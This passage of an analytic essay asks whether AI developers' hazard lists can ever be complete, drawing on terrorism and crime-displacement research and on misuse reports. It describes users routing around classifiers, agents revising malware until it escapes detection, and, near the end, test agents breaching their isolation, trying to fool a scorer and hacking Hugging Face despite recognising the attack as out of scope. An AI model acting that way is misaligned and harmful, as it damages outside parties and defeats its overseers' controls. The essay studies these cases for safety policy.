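The method suits a reactor, where a pump fails by chance. DHS also treated terrorists' decisions as random events, with odds that experts had fixed in advance. The committee pointed out that if a scientific discovery completely changed the estimate of how many people an agent could kill, the model's odds of terrorists choosing that agent would stay the same. Fixed odds also couldn't account for terrorists who watch what the government defends and change their plans.

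The National Academies committee wanted analysts to derive the attacker's choices instead of assuming them. A later chapter, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, describes a model that does this in three steps. The government invests in defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack still available, and the government limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. The committee called the model very conservative because terrorists who want something other than the highest death toll will do less harm than it predicts. It also advised against basing any decisions on the 2006 assessment until DHS had corrected its faults.

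Even with a better model of the attacker, the list would have been incomplete. DHS never considered an attack that used two agents at once, and the committee had to ask separately for a quick way to assess newly recognised threats.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, showed that a ranking of likely attacks can even become wrong because an attacker knows it. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking skips the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. He chooses the middle one, so the attacks that the experts considered most likely never happen. A different attacker, unsure of his own judgement, might copy the experts' view of which attack would work best, in which case any ranking would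 come true, including a random one.

Defenders of the older method suggested that intelligence analysts could account for what terrorists know when estimating the odds. Brown and Cox replied that this may be worse than useless if the terrorists know something the analysts don't.

### Two targets in numbers

In the main example in Brown and Cox, an attacker can try plan A or plan B, perhaps against two different ports, but lacks the resources for both. Everyone believes A has a 30% chance of success and B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts the deaths to 200,000 at whichever is attacked. The attacker wants only to succeed and doesn't care how many people die.

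If he can't learn anything more, he will choose B, and the defender should protect B. But suppose he can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that he learns it would and goes ahead. Otherwise he turns to A, which still has a 30% chance of working. The table shows the expected deaths given these figures.

| Defence | Attacker can't test B first | Attacker tests B first |
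|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| Heavy at A | 600,000 | 612,000 |
| Heavy at B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Light at both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

Against the better-informed attacker, heavy protection at B saves 540,000 lives and light protection at both ports saves 576,000. The best defence has changed, although the ports are the same as before. With heavy protection at B, two-thirds of the remaining deaths come from A, which a defender relying on the original odds would have left unprotected.

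Extra knowledge doesn't always matter. If the attacker's research could only move B's chance to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, he would still choose B every time, and the defender should still protect it.

The attacker in this example switches because B wouldn't have worked anyway. To see what happens when a safeguard causes the switch, suppose instead that a guard at B cuts the chance of success there from 60% to 10%. An attacker who moves to A succeeds 30% of the time. Switching undoes a good part of the guard's benefit, but the attacker's chance of success is still half what it was. If A had offered a 59% chance, the guard would have achieved almost nothing. How much a safeguard helps therefore depends on how good the misuser's second choice is.

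Past success rates can hide this. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, so a defender would naturally guard against A. A's rate was higher because elite attackers had made nearly all the attempts at A, and ordinary attackers nearly all the attempts at B. Both groups did better with B. Elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary attackers 5% and 10%. Pushing everyone from A to B would therefore roughly double the success rate in both groups. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it judged a kind of misuse harmless because the novices who had tried it so far had failed.

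### Metal detectors and kidnappings

The best-known measurement of substitution comes from airport security. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data on several types of transnational terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. They modeled how the number of attacks of each type depended on earlier numbers of the other types, and tested whether the pattern shifted when governments introduced one of six policies.

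Metal detectors reduced hijackings, and incidents involving diplomats fell too. But kidnappings and assassinations increased, as did barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages. Fortifying embassies led to fewer barricade missions and, in the long run, more assassinations. The Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which included two new laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986, had no noticeable lasting effect on attacks against US interests.

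In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders explained that terrorist groups economise on scarce resources much as businesses do, so when one type of attack starts to require more resources, they switch to similar types. According to an article from the NSF, the US government's science funding agency, Sandler concluded that attacking people instead of facilities may have led to fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people.

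This is better evidence for the prediction than anything in the AI record, because the attackers seem to have moved to different kinds of harm and not just to different airports. But it still shows less than the optimizer argument claims. Governments knew about kidnapping and assassination before they installed metal detectors, so the attackers moved to known dangers with weaker defences and didn't have to discover one that was missing from every list.

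The evidence has other weaknesses. Counts of incidents can't show that the people who would have hijacked planes were the ones who took up kidnapping. Metal detectors also arrived at US airports at about the time punishment became harsher. Landes, in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, found that the authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976, and that sentences from 1972 to 1974 averaged almost 30 years. Fear of prison may therefore explain some of the fall in hijackings.

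Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review, reported that there were almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism. It accepted that metal detectors reduce hijackings but said only that attackers might shift to other kinds of attack. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, also discussed metal detectors and objected to the common assumption that such displacement is inevitable. They cited a long tradition of crime research suggesting that displacement often depends on the details of the incidents.

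### How often ordinary crime moves

That research covers far more cases than the work on terrorism. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed projects that tried to make a crime harder or riskier to commit in a particular setting, with measures such as better locks or lighting. They found 102 evaluations that allowed them to look for displacement, with 574 observations in total. Displacement appeared in 26% of these. In 27%, crime also fell somewhere the project hadn't set out to protect, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. A closer analysis of 13 studies suggested that when crime moved to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the project's reduction.

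Those percentages are shares of observations, so they don't mean that a quarter of burglars moved elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* says that two independent reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and recommends using the figures only as a general guide.

Evaluators can also find only the kind of movement they look for. If they count burglaries in the next street, they will miss a burglar who moves to another town. A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, addressed part of this problem by examining 43 studies of larger areas, and it also found that displacement was uncommon. But counting burglaries over a larger area still misses burglars who switch to another crime, such as card fraud.

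Many offenders evidently don't look for the next best crime when the first is blocked. If they all behaved like the AI in Yudkowsky's story, displacement would be close to universal. Diffusion may happen partly because offenders don't know exactly where the extra protection ends, so they also avoid some unguarded places. The same uncertainty might discourage a casual misuser of a chatbot, who can't tell which requests will lead to a ban. It would probably have less effect on a professional who doesn't mind losing accounts.

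### What blocked users of Claude did

In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military institute on changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer knew that these customers disliked refusals and had built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude refused.

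Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, but the operator returned within days. The developer then changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this after the developer described the problem as excessive refusals. Meanwhile, the virus research continued, and Claude helped edit the written results.

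In the second case, a researcher was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 over several weeks, then moved to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 4. Both belong to the company's weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that they gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis, and much less help than a stronger model would have. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own safeguards, though it is consistent with the company's account of the two models' limited skill at expert biology.

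The scientists in these two cases are misusers only in that they evaded Anthropic's access rules to do work it tries to restrict. Their responses still show what determined people do when a classifier blocks them.

GTG-20006 is a clearer case of hostile intent. Anthropic links the group to Russian state espionage and says its findings are consistent with public reports connecting it to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. It had AI agents monitor whether security products were detecting its malware. When one did, the agents rebuilt and revised the malware until it escaped detection. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

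Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise a piece of malware, because the attackers had to write something new. Anthropic thinks a capable attacker could now, at least in theory, replace malware faster than defenders can learn to detect it. However, the agents had the narrow task of adapting a tool the group already used, for espionage it had already planned.

The table lists these cases with two others from the same report: Alibaba's covert copying of Claude, and a Russian procurement manager who used Claude to get around European trade controls.

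| Who | What a defender blocked | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller platform | Biology requests to Claude | The company and the model | Research on the virus |
| Influenza researcher | Work on Anthropic's stronger models | The model | Research on bird flu |
| GTG-20006 | Malware that security products recognised | The malware | Espionage |
| Alibaba | A pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts | The accounts | Copying Claude |
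| Procurement manager | Direct supply of European goods | The trade route | Buying the goods for Russian customers |

### Another provider is not another harm

All five found a way to continue, so the prediction holds if switching to another company, model or account counts as moving to what is unguarded. But none switched to another kind of harm, which is the only change that would test what is on a hazard list.

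When the reseller platform sent a refused request to a competitor, the danger was still biological. Anthropic had listed that danger and built a classifier for it, which stopped Claude from helping. If the competitor's developer had never tested for this kind of work or guarded against it, its own list of dangers may have failed, but Anthropic doesn't name the competitor, so outsiders can't tell. The developer might not have had a list at all, since several large AI companies still hadn't published a framework by 2025.

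One company's safeguards may not stop misusers who can switch to a less strict company. The National Research Council's committee illustrated this kind of gap in coverage with the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. In the National Academies' account, terrorists checked in a bag containing a bomb in Malta, where the airline's security was minimal. Airports in Frankfurt and London didn't inspect the bag because each assumed the first airport had. Similarly, a platform that can send a request to any of several AI companies is limited only by the restrictions of the most permissive one, and adding more hazards to Anthropic's list wouldn't change that.

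A safeguard can still be useful when a misuser switches to an alternative, provided the alternative is worse. The influenza researcher ended up with models that could do little more than clerical work. If an unguarded model elsewhere had been nearly as good as Anthropic's best, the classifier would have delayed the researcher only for as long as it took to switch.

Blocked misusers might instead switch to a different kind of harm. Someone whom a chatbot refused to help with a pathogen might ask about explosives, and someone blocked from hacking a power company might attack its equipment with a drone. None of the AI cases described so far follows that pattern, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because developers can't track people who leave their services.

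Developers could search their own records for some of the blocked misusers who move to unguarded harms. Many refusals don't lead to a ban, so a developer could check whether users who were refused help with a listed hazard later asked about an unlisted one more often than similar users did. This check would miss anyone who left, but it would give a first estimate of how often misusers switch to a different harm rather than just try another method for the same one.

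### What limits people

The misuser's aim is probably the most important limit on where they can move. A virologist who wants to study a particular virus gains nothing from help with a missile, and a spy who wants Ukrainian drone designs can't get them by running a romance scam. Terrorists in the 1970s could switch methods more easily, because a kidnapping could win attention or concessions much as a hijacking could.

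Criminals who want money can be flexible about their victims. Anthropic describes an affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside, so the affiliate didn't need any particular company to be vulnerable. But someone who wants money has little reason to move from extortion to mass killing, which is harder and pays worse. The people most likely to switch between severe harms are those who want destruction or political attention and don't much mind how they get it. There are probably few of them, but hazard lists matter most for stopping them.

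Many others stay close to what they already know, partly out of habit and partly because new skills and contacts take time to build. A group that has learned to take hostages will find kidnapping easier than biology. This agrees with Enders's expectation that terrorists move to similar attacks. A list can therefore leave out many hazards without much consequence if the people it blocks can't use them.

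A safeguard that would stop most individuals may do little against the customers of a business that sells ways around it. The scientists on the reseller platform didn't have to find a permissive model themselves, because the developer had found one for all of them.

Fear of punishment has affected hijackers. *Testing a rational choice model*, a statistical study of hijackings before 1986, found that new attempts were less likely when metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints made arrest more certain. Hijackers also risked their lives. Landes counted seven deaths among 68 offenders after mid-1971, and none before. A chatbot's refusal carries no such risk, and the reseller platform recovered from its ban within days. People working for their own government have even less to fear, unless they travel abroad and risk arrest there.

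The risk of discovery may matter more than the ban itself. The National Academies committee thought that even suicide attackers fear capture more than death. Its models also suggested that as defences improve, terrorists have to spread their effort across more kinds of attack, which gives the authorities more chances to detect them. Similarly, one blocked grant application led Anthropic to the reseller platform, which had dozens of users, but detection didn't stop the service for long.

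People often stop searching when they find something that works. The influenza researcher carried on for weeks with weak models, and GTG-20006 had its agents stop revising the malware once it escaped detection. Attackers who behave like this may never discover the gap that would let them do the most damage.

Some misusers do search more thoroughly. Anthropic reports that one AI lab, trying to extract Claude's private reasoning, tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, and the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. This was a wide search by human standards, but the lab used it only to find better ways of copying Claude, which had been its goal from the start.

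## Whether hazard lists recover once misuse exposes a gap

The fourth prediction was that adding entries would never complete a hazard list, because after each addition another severe harm from outside the list would sooner or later occur. To test this, we would need a history in which misuse exposes a gap, the developer adds an entry, and misusers then find another gap. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have all revised their frameworks or safeguards since 2025, but rarely in response to misuse.

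### From detection to a changed list

A full repair has five steps. The developer detects the misuse, investigates who is behind it, bans the accounts, changes a safeguard to make a repeat harder, and finally changes the hazard list.

Detection is difficult when every request looks innocent. The Russian procurement manager in Anthropic's September 2026 report asked for supplier lookups, price quotes and tender documents, which any purchasing clerk might want. The groups developing weapons split their work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. Investigators therefore have to look at the whole account and who seems to be using it. Anthropic's classifier had already blocked the requests about the mosquito-borne virus, and the company investigated further partly because the user planned to do the work at a military institute.

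A ban is quick, but it only removes access to one company's models. By the time Anthropic banned the missile developers in Yemen, they had built simulation software that runs offline without Claude.

Anthropic says it used what it learned from its investigations to improve its safeguards. The most concrete result is new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, also built tests of whether models can locate people from fragments of information or engineer a drone to strike a moving target. Someone seeking help with a missile now faces much the same kind of defence as someone seeking help with a pathogen. But Anthropic's framework has no threshold for conventional weapons, so even a model that did extremely well on the new tests wouldn't trigger any of the framework's commitments.

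Most of the repairs Anthropic describes stop at this fourth step. Its usage policy already prohibited the misuse, so it could improve a filter without deciding whether the harm belonged among the most severe. Adding a harm to the hazard list is a bigger commitment, because it can require tests and safeguards for every future model and may delay a release. It also involves more senior people. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders approve or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

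Anthropic's talks with MITRE about extending the ATT&CK catalogue come closer to the fifth step. While studying accounts it had banned, Anthropic noticed that the catalogue had no entry for software that lets a model chain the stages of an attack together. If MITRE adds one, misuse will have changed a list, though one that covers attack methods rather than severe harms.

### What prompted each revision

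Google DeepMind made the clearest addition to the misuse part of a framework. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. They credited the company's own research, work with outside experts and lessons from using earlier versions, and named no incident. Google DeepMind therefore added the hazard before anyone was known to have caused severe harm that way.

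In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked capability levels" in some areas, to help it notice less extreme risks sooner. A year earlier, OpenAI had removed the Low and Medium levels from its own framework. thezvi valued those levels as a scale for comparing how dangerous different models were, though he conceded that they might look useless, since every new model would be at least Low and OpenAI was willing to release a Medium one. Lower levels can give earlier warning only of hazards that are already listed.

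Anthropic widened its restrictions on biology because it could no longer rule out that its models would help an expert with dangerous research. It launched recent models, most notably Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The misuse cases also led it to conclude that it should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has verified. This changes who gets access without changing the hazard list.

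Cybersecurity had been on OpenAI's list since 2023, and the company tightened its approach as test scores rose. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that performance on capture-the-flag challenges (practice hacking exercises) rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with a newer model that November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach the High level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

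Eleven days later OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives two reasons, neither of which involved an outside misuser: Astra's possible capabilities, and a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by another unreleased OpenAI model.

| Change | Main reason | Effect on the hazard list |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation, September 2025 | Its own research | New entry |
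| Google DeepMind adds lower levels, April 2026 | Earlier warning | New levels for existing areas |
| OpenAI publishes its governance framework, May 2026 | California and EU law | A second list with different entries |
| Anthropic restricts more biology, 2026 | Model capability | None |
| Anthropic adds weapons classifiers, 2026 | Misuse | None |
| OpenAI announces a rewrite, August 2026 | Model capability and the models' own conduct | Not yet known |

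Misuse was the main reason for only one of these changes, and that one altered a safeguard. Developers don't publish everything that influences their lists, so they may also have considered misuse when they revised them. Even so, the public record doesn't much resemble the series of patches in Yudkowsky's story.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

The rewritten framework does not seem to have appeared by 1 December 2026. OpenAI's August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), says that it will combine safeguards across training and release, and take more account of the environments in which models run. Constantin reported that most of the existing document dated from December 2023. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the 2025 version didn't yet specify how OpenAI would respond to a Critical model. OpenAI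 therefore had a gap in its planned response to cyberattack, although the hazard was on its list.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". A month later it revised its Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

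On 18 November OpenAI described in a document how it manages risk from training to release. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI now keeps its frontier training environments off the live internet and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The document also covers protecting released models against misuse, but it describes the company's practices and doesn't replace the framework.

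Some of the newer work does look for dangers nobody has listed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI is giving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal systems, partly to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour after training. This partly revives the idea, in OpenAI (2023), of a process for identifying unknown risks. But the assignments ITPro describes all concern the models' conduct and how well OpenAI monitors it, rather than kinds of human misuse that the company has overlooked.

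The fourth prediction therefore remains mostly untested. In the 14 months after Google DeepMind added manipulation to its hazard list, published misuse cases revealed no severe harm of a kind missing from the new list. This is only slight evidence against the prediction, because those cases also contained no clear example of severe harm from a listed hazard.

### The case that misuse is correctable

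A developer may not need a complete hazard list if it can close each gap before someone does great damage through it. Misuse is frequent, so developers have many failures to learn from, and most of it does too little damage to count as severe. Developers can also monitor the requests people send to models that run on the developers' own computers.

Anthropic argues that this gives AI companies information that governments lack. For example, the researcher who wanted progress reports to be vague about toxins still had to reveal the project to Claude to get help with the reports. Governments and outside investigators have historically reconstructed weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, whereas Anthropic could find the Yemeni group while it was still developing its missiles.

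Misusers also can't stop a developer from changing its defences, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's story eventually could. For example, a fraudster can't prevent Anthropic from retraining a classifier. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that people can benefit from regularly revising an AI's goal gives some theoretical support to revising defences, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework a "living document".

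Better safeguards sometimes make an adversary give up on a target. Anthropic says Zhipu, a Chinese AI lab, tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, found its safeguards hard to get past and eventually stopped trying. But Zhipu also ran a campaign to copy hacking skills from another American company's top model.

The argument depends on whether a warning comes before a disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each use of a gap has a 1% chance (*p*) of causing severe harm, and that the developer notices each less damaging use with probability *d*. The probability that severe harm occurs before the developer notices a lesser use is then *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). The last column shows the result if misusers get 20 more uses while the developer makes the repair.

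| Lesser uses the developer notices | Chance of severe harm with immediate repair | Chance with 20 more uses before repair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 17% | 32% |
| 1% | 50% | 59% |

A developer that sees half of the less harmful uses and reacts immediately will nearly always get a warning in time. If it sees only one in a hundred, it has an even chance. Even after a timely warning, a disaster can still happen if the developer is slow to repair the gap. If a kind of misuse causes severe harm half the time, a developer that notices half of the other uses and repairs the gap immediately still has a two-in-three chance of first learning about the gap from a disaster.

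### What developers can't see or take back

Anthropic's cases suggest that developers see the most dangerous users least clearly. The platform for virologists hid its customers' requests by using a service with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store what users send. Resellers mix customers' requests, so a single account may represent more than a dozen unrelated people. The Chinese researcher who wrote software for planning attacks on air defences used a model on an internal network alongside Claude, and Anthropic would not have seen anything done only on that model.

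The misuse that developers find most easily may also come from the least competent people. Anthropic notes that an openly stated wish to cause harm often suggests an unsophisticated user, since a careful one can make each request look like ordinary science. Some users may not know the purpose of their own work. Most of the thousands of researchers at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research. So the frequency of small, visible failures is weak evidence of how often a developer would notice a serious one.

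Some failures are permanent even if the developer notices them. A company that releases a model's weights can't recall the copies, so it can correct only later models. Distillation creates a similar problem for models that a company keeps on its own computers. Anthropic banned Alibaba's accounts, but says Alibaba had already used Claude's answers to help train three versions of its Qwen models.

The argument that hazard lists can be corrected after misuse is also weakest for the hazards that frameworks exist to prevent. OpenAI lists a hazard only if its harm is instantaneous or irremediable, and learning from the first case of such a harm does little to help its victims. Correcting the list afterward is a good response to romance scams, but it would be a poor response to a pandemic unless failed attempts and near misses gave enough warning.

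I think this is the strongest reply, although it applies only to gaps that lead to such harms.

### Approaches that don't need a complete list

Adding an entry is the repair that burdens most users least, because it restricts only requests related to the new hazard. The developer pays for new tests and safeguards, and some honest users get refusals. The main drawback is that someone has to think of the hazard first.

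Under denial by default, the developer instead decides what to permit and blocks everything else, much as Yudkowsky proposed limiting an AI to strategies that people have approved. An attack nobody has imagined then fails unless it resembles something permitted. OpenAI's decision to keep training environments off the live internet follows this principle, since the company doesn't have to predict what a model might do online.

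A list of approved uses is much harder to apply to a public chatbot, whose value comes from answering questions its developer didn't anticipate. Even in biology, a broad ban would block valuable work. Botulinum toxin is a potential weapon, but it also treats migraines, and researchers have tested pufferfish poison as a treatment for cancer pain. The list also wouldn't stop every misuser. The studio behind the fake dating apps gave Claude instructions that looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, which a developer might well have approved.

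Trusted access is a compromise in which the developer blocks a sensitive field by default and opens it to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic thinks advanced biology needs both trusted access and classifiers, supported by evidence about the user's account and institution and enough stored data to detect misuse. Honest scientists would have to prove who they are and give up some privacy, and those without a recognised institution might not get access.

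An example with invented numbers shows how many honest requests a verification requirement could block. Suppose a model receives a million honest biology requests and 100 dangerous ones, 20 of which belong to pathways missing from the list. Classifiers built from the list stop 90% of the 80 listed requests, miss the other 20, and wrongly block 0.5% of the honest ones. This lets 28 dangerous requests through and blocks 5,000 honest ones. Now suppose the developer requires verification instead, and that people who can't or won't verify themselves account for 30% of the honest requests and 90% of the dangerous ones. This lets ten dangerous requests through and blocks 300,000 honest ones. Compared with the classifiers, verification blocks about 16,000 more honest requests for each additional dangerous one it stops. That could be justified to prevent a pandemic, but hardly to prevent a romance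 scam.

Trusted access still depends on a short list of fields that the developer decides need verification. It can cover unknown pathways within biology, but not a danger in a field that nobody thought to restrict.

A developer could instead tie its safeguards to a model's general ability. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared limits under which companies would have to prove their safeguards adequate before a model passed a set level. The leaders would base these levels largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would then not have to guess which skill leads to which harm, so the proposal answers part of Collman and colleagues' criticism. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses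 improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal could also delay harmless uses of a model as well as dangerous ones, and it leaves open who would enforce the limits.

Monitoring can catch some unlisted behaviour without blocking it in advance, but it takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new system for watching models during training and testing adds about 20% to the computation it monitors. A similar system for monitoring public use would also need access to what users write, which zero data retention is meant to prevent.

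Verification is also weak because many of the misusers Anthropic caught were already good at faking identities. The Chinese company Moonshot used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to reach Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China. Stricter checks would make it harder to fake an identity, but a scientist at a real state laboratory could pass them honestly, as could a colleague who didn't know what the research was for.

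## Whether search by a model differs in kind from human misuse

Every misuser described so far had a goal and used a model to reach it. During 2026, developers and government testers also reported cases in which models used harmful methods that nobody had asked for. If a model's search for such methods is only faster and wider than a person's, the record of human misuse is a reasonable guide to how well hazard lists will work against it, but we may learn little from that record if the search differs in kind.

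### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent, a copy of a model that works through a long task using software tools, gets a program with a specified flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment, and switched off its cyber classifiers to see the models' full ability.

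Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of them.

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

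The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation under the same title, writes that within four hours they had a method that would produce the flag for any task. But they had read the academic paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the flag it already had.

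Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrative access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day and disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be responsible.

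The investigators couldn't examine some important questions, such as whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed a list of seven questions with the investigators. It could also redact non-public information, though they say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

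### Cases at other organisations

The Decoder, citing METR, reports that Anthropic's agents have also escaped closed environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations.

The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 of its own runs, so at most about one run in six included such an action. The sample is small, but it includes the number of attempts, which the published record of human misuse lacks.

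### Whether the harm was on the list

Hugging Face suffered a cyberattack, and OpenAI has listed cybersecurity as a hazard since 2023. The agents were taking a test of their cybersecurity ability at the time. OpenAI's governance framework, published six weeks earlier, came close to describing the rest of the incident. Its loss-of-control category covers a model that evades its developer's controls, and autonomous conduct that would be theft if a person did it. OpenAI also used closed environments as a safeguard against unauthorised network activity. Because OpenAI had tested for this hazard and guarded against it beforehand, the incident was mainly a safeguard failure.

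OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its governance framework were both weaker for a model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The Preparedness Framework ties most of its High safeguards to release, and the governance framework covers internal models only in some cases. In August OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs and that it had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

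In February, safety experts had already claimed that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which it said this one hadn't shown. After the July attack, Fortune (2026) observed that agents which had reportedly worked independently for days seemed to meet that condition.

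Anthropic's breaches are harder to classify, because an attack on an outside organisation doesn't clearly fit any of the four thresholds in Anthropic's framework. As with the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the same event could count as a safeguard failure under OpenAI's framework and a list failure under Anthropic's, although Anthropic plainly knew that models could hack. The European Code of Practice requires its signatories to address loss of control, but whether each of the Institute's 19 actions was listed depends on what the model's developer had tested or guarded against.

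The two reports on Hugging Face show what happens when many agents search persistently for a way around an obstacle. The damage they describe is far below 50 deaths or $1 billion. None of the evidence here supports the optimizer argument with an example of a harm that nobody had thought of.

### Khlaaf's objection

The day after OpenAI disclosed its role, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control". According to Common Dreams, she thought people were mistaking a faulty reward function for autonomy, when the AI was doing a task that OpenAI had directed it to do and given it access for. She added that very few people understood the limits of the closed environments or the tools that developers give an AI. On this view, the attack resulted from bad engineering and did not involve a new kind of adversary.

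OpenAI's later findings support much of her explanation. In training, models had sometimes earned a reward after probing their surroundings for tools they weren't supposed to use. This behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, which OpenAI had also trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. In the July tests, agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more time to reason, and 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved.

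But the agents didn't have permission to attack Hugging Face. They had been told to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined the attack because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. OpenAI also describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

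Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, drew a different lesson from the same disclosure. He said that the AI itself was the attacker, and that an AI can cause harm without anyone misusing it. His view is compatible with Khlaaf's account of the cause. Yudkowsky's imaginary AI also does what its score rewards, and the optimizer argument doesn't require a deeper purpose.

Her objection limits the comparison with human misusers. OpenAI chose the agents' goal, trained them to be persistent and switched off some of their safeguards, whereas a fraudster who opens an account brings a goal the company didn't choose. If a different reward would have prevented the July attack, OpenAI can address part of the problem by changing how it trains its agents, which it can't do with a fraudster.

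### The case for a difference of degree

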